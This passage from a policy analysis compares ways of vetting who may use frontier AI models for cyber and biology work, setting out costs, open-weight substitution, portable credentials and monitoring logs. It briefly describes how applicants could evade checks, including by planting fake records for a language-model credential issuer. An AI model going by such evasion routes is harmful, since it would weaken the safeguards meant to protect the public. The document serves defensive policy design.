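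Averages can also hide weak supervision. "Supervision stops half" could mean that every employer catches half of its misusers, or that half of the employers catch all of theirs and the rest catch none. If the misusers are spread evenly, both give 2.6. But someone planning a theft would rather work where nobody is watching. If all the misusers ended up at the lax employers, supervision would stop nobody and the figure would go back to 5.25. So the developer has to know how each organization supervises its users. One way to find out is to ask a random sample of organizations for records of recent reviews.

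### Honest users and lost work

If the personal check also rejects 2% of honest applicants, it would turn away about 1,500 honest employees to exclude 2.25 misusers, and about 400 honest lone users to exclude 1.2.

If each honest user does $20,000 worth of defensive work a year that would be impossible without the model, the employees' check costs $30 million in lost work. Supervision would have caught half of the excluded misusers anyway, so the check prevents about 1.1 misuses, at roughly $27 million each. For the lone users, the check costs $8 million, or less than $7 million per misuse prevented. It therefore prevents about four times as much misuse per dollar among people who work alone. This supports putting more effort into checking individuals, but not excluding them.

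The check itself is cheap by comparison. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of an ID check at under $2 per user, so checking all 75,000 employees would cost less than $150,000. An ID check alone probably wouldn't exclude 30% of misusers, but even a much more expensive check could pay for itself if it rejected fewer honest people. Letting rejected applicants reapply, as Anthropic does after seven days, also recovers some of the lost work. It helps honest people who sent the wrong document, but also impostors who return with a better forgery.

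Excluding lone users altogether would cost far more. The check would approve about 19,600 honest people, whose work would be worth $392 million a year, along with 2.8 misusers. Excluding them all would be worthwhile only if the average misuse did more than $140 million of harm. Most data breaches cost much less. An attack that shut down a power grid could cost more, and an engineered pandemic would cost so much more that the lost work would hardly matter.

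### Attackers with other models

Rejecting an attacker prevents less harm if the attacker can download a comparable open-weight model (one whose weights are public). Suppose half of the misusers could do the same damage that way. Giving the lone users access would then cause 1.4 extra misuses instead of 2.8, and excluding the lone users would make sense only if each misuse did more than $280 million of harm.

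But honest users can also download the model. If it could also replace half of their work, excluding them would cost half as much and the threshold would fall back to $140 million. Open-weight models therefore strengthen the case for wide access only if attackers can use them more easily than defenders can. That may well be true, because an attacker can strip out the safeguards and ignore company policy, while a bank might not let its staff run an unapproved model on its code.

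In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* attributes part of that lead to defenders using frontier models while attackers use widely available open-weight ones. It presents its chart of the gap as an illustration, not a measurement, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling frontier models to defenders. If the lead is real but short, a three-month review uses up much of it.

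Specialized biology tools are already widely available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In another study, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Vetting the users of Claude or GPT doesn't restrict people who download these tools, but it could still matter for those who need a general model to explain how to use them.

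### How portable credentials would work

A verifiable credential is a digital statement about its holder, signed by an issuer such as a university or an identity-checking company. The holder keeps it in a digital wallet and shows it to a verifier, in this case an AI developer, which checks the signature without relying on a central identity provider. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, maintains a common format. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity systems for AI agents, describes a further step, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets the holder prove one fact without revealing the rest. A bug hunter could prove they had passed a background check without giving the developer their name.

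The same technique can prevent verifiers from linking one holder's activity across services. This protects a researcher's privacy, but it would also help someone who split a harmful project between two developers so that neither saw all of it. An access program would probably need a compromise in which each developer sees a different pseudonym for the same holder, and an independent body can match the pseudonyms after a serious incident.

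Chew (2026), in *Know Your Researcher Bio*, built a prototype credential system for biology researchers at a hackathon in April. A human reviewer examines the applicant's file and approves certain uses, and the issuer signs a credential that lists them. The researcher can then present the credential to an AI tool, a DNA synthesis company or a benchtop DNA synthesizer. Each checks whether the signature is valid, whether it trusts the issuer, whether the credential is still valid, whether the person presenting it is the holder, and whether it covers the request. Each then applies its own rules and never receives the applicant's file. If the list of revoked credentials is out of date, the system refuses access.

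The prototype handled all 22 of its verification tests correctly, as well as eight invented applicants, including an independent researcher and a laboratory in the Global South. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not whether reviewers would judge real applicants well. Chew also accepts that a credential doesn't solve the problems of insider threats, coercion, or people who change after the review.

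Few organizations use such systems yet. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) blames the complexity of existing designs, most of which can only handle structured data. It proposes having a language model read private records from a verified source, such as an e-mail or bank account, and issue a credential about what it finds. This might suit a tester whose best evidence is confidential, since the model could certify years of client work without revealing the clients. But an applicant could plant misleading material in a genuine account, for example by having friends send fake thank-you letters, and the paper identifies this kind of manipulation as a central threat.

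Developers would also have to agree on which issuers to trust. Microsoft uses credentials from selected identity companies to vet its business partners, and it warns in its documentation that "anyone can issue verified credentials about anything." If developers accepted 20 issuers, an impostor would apply to the most careless one.

Sharing one good check could still be safer than running several. Suppose three developers each stop 30% of attackers, and their checks are independent. An attacker who applies to all three has a 97% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.3³). With a single shared check, the chance falls to 70%, though an attacker who passes gets access to all three models. If the models are good substitutes for each other, an attacker has little need for more than one, so the shared check is safer. The gap would be smaller in practice, because three developers looking at the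 same passport would tend to make the same mistakes.

An honest applicant whom the shared check wrongly rejects, however, loses access to all three models at once. Portable credentials would therefore need a better appeal process than any one developer's program.

They would also need a shared way to cancel access. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A list of revoked credentials could build on that agreement. But the list would contain accusations against named people, so the Forum's members would have to agree on what counts as proof and how someone gets off the list.

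### The four applicants

The bug hunter, the 60-person red team, the small testing firm and the postdoctoral virologist would do quite differently under the five designs.

| Design | Bug hunter | Red team of 60 | Small firm with freelancers | Virologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual credentials | Can qualify with an ID and past finds | Needs 60 applications | Staff and freelancers apply separately | Can qualify with publications |
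| Open license | Excluded without a company | Needs one application | Adds freelancers freely | Depends on the university |
| Capped license | Excluded without a company | Fits within 75 seats | Needs a seat and a check for each freelancer | Depends on the university |
| Sponsorship | Needs someone to vouch | Has no need of it | Can sponsor freelancers | Can use it between jobs |
| Portable credentials | One check for several developers | New members join faster | Freelancers bring their check with them | Keeps proof of identity and training |

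The bug hunter's most plausible sponsor is a bug-bounty platform. It earns money from their work and already has years of their reports, so it could judge their skill better than an AI developer could. The developer would probably have to cap the platform's liability to get it to agree. If the platform still refuses, the bug hunter is better off with an individual or portable credential.

The red team fits either kind of license. Individual credentials would be a poor choice, because the team would have to file 60 applications and the employer couldn't cut off someone it had fired.

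If a personal check takes two weeks, a freelancer the small firm hires for three weeks will spend most of the contract waiting. A portable credential could confirm who the freelancer is within minutes. The firm would then assign them a seat, limit it to the client's systems and close it when the contract ends. This works better than using the license alone, which contains no information about the freelancer, or the credential alone, which doesn't show whether the client has given permission.

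When the virologist moves to another university, a portable credential would carry over proof of identity, training and past work. It shouldn't include permission to design viral variants, since the new university has to confirm the project and the laboratory. Under a content-based system like Wybitul's, the virologist could keep using less sensitive help in the meantime to finish analyzing old data. The former university might also sponsor that work, although it would have little reason to supervise someone who had left.

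### Which conditions favor which unit

The choice of design depends most on how severe a misuse would be. If a typical misuse would do a few million dollars of damage, a developer can accept several a year in return for the work of thousands of lone defenders, and individual credentials are enough. If one misuse could kill thousands of people, the developer should require both individual and institutional checks and approve very few users. For the riskiest biology models, *Know Your Scientist* suggests that a federal agency could also vet researchers, while their institutions would still do the main evaluation. It acknowledges that this would be the hardest of its options to set up.

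The need for physical facilities favors granting access to organizations, because a laboratory has an owner, a location and equipment that someone can inspect. Carter and Butchello warn that an AI tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight than one that only produces designs. A developer could reasonably require an institution for the robot-connected tool and accept individuals for the design-only one.

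It also matters whether the experts work in organizations. Licensing only organizations excludes volunteers and independent researchers from a cyber program, but it excludes few of the people who legitimately grow dangerous viruses. Computational biology falls in between, and sponsorship or portable credentials would suit it better than a strict rule in either direction.

The last condition is whether the developer can monitor use. If so, it can admit individuals on weaker evidence and watch what they do. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed said that even the number and pattern of a user's queries can reveal something unusual, and heavy users could face further checks. If the customer keeps its prompts private or runs the model on its own computers, someone inside the organization has to monitor use instead, which doesn't work for an individual who has no colleagues to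 do it.

Such a customer could at least keep records that are hard to alter. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose logs in which each entry is cryptographically tied to the one before, so later changes can be detected. They consider the technology mature. The larger obstacles are that nobody is in charge of running a shared system, the burden would fall unevenly across laboratories, and institutions have few people to review the records. Before relying on an organization's own monitoring, a developer should therefore ask who will read the logs and how often.
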